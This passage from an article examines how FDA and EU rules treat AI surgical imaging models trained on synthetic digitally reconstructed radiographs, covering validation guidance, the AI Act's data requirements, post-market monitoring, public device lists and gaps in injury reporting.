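A renderer is a physical simulation, so it falls under another final FDA guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which covers models based on physics or other first principles. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, the guidance does not cover standalone machine-learning models. A manufacturer could therefore use it to support the renderer, but not the network trained on the renderer's images.

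The guidance builds on ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard under which a simulation needs more support when a decision depends heavily on it and a wrong decision could do serious harm. A company that trains on DRRs but tests on several hundred patients depends little on the realism of its renderer, because poor training images would lead to poor test results. If a company instead offers accuracy on DRRs as its main evidence, that evidence depends on the renderer, and the company would need to show that the DRRs match real X-rays under the conditions of use.

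FDA does accept simulated and phantom data for one purpose, testing whether a device gives consistent results. A developer could render the same pelvis 100 times with new noise each time and measure how much the estimated pose varies. This test would not detect a constant error, such as every estimated pose being 10 mm too deep.

The rules for robots are less settled. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes plans for a two-day workshop on evaluating robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. Industry and patient groups have since asked the agency to address questions about simulation and animal testing in the draft guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The agency's answers will matter to developers of systems like Klitzner and colleagues' cannula policy, which so far has been tested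 almost entirely in simulation.

### Two sets of rules in Europe

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence, surveillance after release and reports of serious incidents. It has no specific provisions on synthetic training data. The AI Act will add some duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes most AI-enabled medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that only devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as certain low-risk ones, may fall outside that category.

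Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that an amendment has moved the start for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. The article doesn't set a minimum share of real images or require a test at a second hospital. For DRRs, it will be hard to decide what "representative" means. Gao and colleagues' synthetic hip images, for example, cover many viewing angles but show only 20 people.

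Manufacturers lobbied to stay under the device rules alone. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, argues that these rules are already rigorous and that the AI Act would add complexity without raising standards. Baker McKenzie also considers the device rules a better basis, but concedes that the AI Act addresses the quality of training data more explicitly. The industry has a reasonable point about clinical evidence, since a demanding test on patients should expose a poor training set whatever the legal requirements for training data. Its argument is weaker when the test is small, because a reviewer then has more need to know what data the model was trained on.

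### Monitoring after release

A model can get worse without anyone changing it, for example when a hospital buys a new C-arm or a software update sharpens the images differently. FDA recommends that manufacturers check for such shifts in the input, for corrupted data, and for changes in patients or in users' behaviour. It warns that people are less likely to notice a decline when the device is part of a highly automated process, which is a particular concern for a robot that acts on the model's output.

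The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission unless the rules for that type of device call for one. It can make a plan a condition of premarket approval, or require one for a new device type after a De Novo request.

Changes in the images are much easier to monitor than changes in accuracy. Software can record the C-arm model, the image settings and the brightness of each X-ray, but it can't calculate the error of a pose without a reference pose, which clinical images rarely have. A manufacturer could count how often surgeons reject or repeat a registration, but that count would miss the errors surgeons accept, and it could fall as they trust the system more.

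CT scans after surgery would help, because they show where the screw ended up. But they would not show whether a misplaced screw was due to the model's error or to the drill slipping on the bone. To distinguish the two, the manufacturer would need the X-rays from the operation and the pose that the software estimated for each one.

### What the public can see

FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices with links to summaries of many of its decisions. MedTech Dive reports that the agency authorized a record 331 of these devices in 2025, and more than 1,400 between 1995 and the list's March 2026 update. FDA updated the list again on 4 September (*CDRH New*, 2026), and IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports 1,614 entries after that update, 76% of them in radiology.

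The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices is a poor guide to which models were trained on DRRs, because it doesn't record training data. The product codes are also broad. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that 58 of the 211 new devices in the July 2025 update had a code for automated radiological image processing. That code doesn't distinguish products that read fluoroscopy during surgery from those that process CT scans beforehand.

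FDA finds devices for the list through AI-related terms or through their classification, so the list might omit a product whose maker describes it only as "automatic registration". Since 16 November 2026, under an executive order, FDA (2026) has used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents, so a thorough search now needs both terms. Older guidance remains in effect as written.

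The summaries leave out most of what manufacturers submit, as Carey notes. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to prefer this, because FDA wants submissions to describe a model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one, and competitors could use a published description to do so. The agency is now considering another confidential channel, in which developers of general-purpose foundation models would file information for use in device reviews. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves.

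FDA acknowledges that the public has consistently asked for more information about how manufacturers design and validate these devices. Its draft includes a sample model card, a short standard description of a model and the evidence for it, but manufacturers don't have to use one. Surgeons need details of a network's testing more than its design, and a company could publish the number of patients, hospitals and C-arm models in its test, and how many of the images were synthetic, without helping anyone copy the network.

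### What reports of harm would miss

US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, along with certain corrections and recalls. These reports help identify dramatic failures, but a silent failure can go unreported at several points.

Suppose a model gives a badly wrong pose in 100 of 10,000 operations. Surgeons notice 70 of the errors before drilling, and the other 30 each lead to a misplaced screw. Six of those patients have symptoms that lead to a CT scan, and in three of these cases the surgeon blames the anatomy or their own technique. The manufacturer hears of three injuries, or 0.03% of operations, although the model failed in 1%. The 70 near misses could count as malfunctions, but only if someone recognizes a fault in the software and reports it.

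These numbers are invented, but misplaced screws do go unnoticed. This happened in a study of iliosacral screws by Rommens and colleagues, which involved no AI. About three-quarters of the screws in that study never had a follow-up CT scan.

Even a full injury report may not show whether synthetic training contributed. A recall notice, for example, can state that navigation software showed an instrument in the wrong place without mentioning whether the software used a learned model. To trace the error to the training images, an investigator would need the X-ray, the CT scan, the exact software version and the correct pose. They could then test the model on the X-ray and a matching DRR, as Jecklin and colleagues did for the spine. But hospitals rarely keep such X-rays, so the most important evidence would often be gone before anyone knew to look for it.
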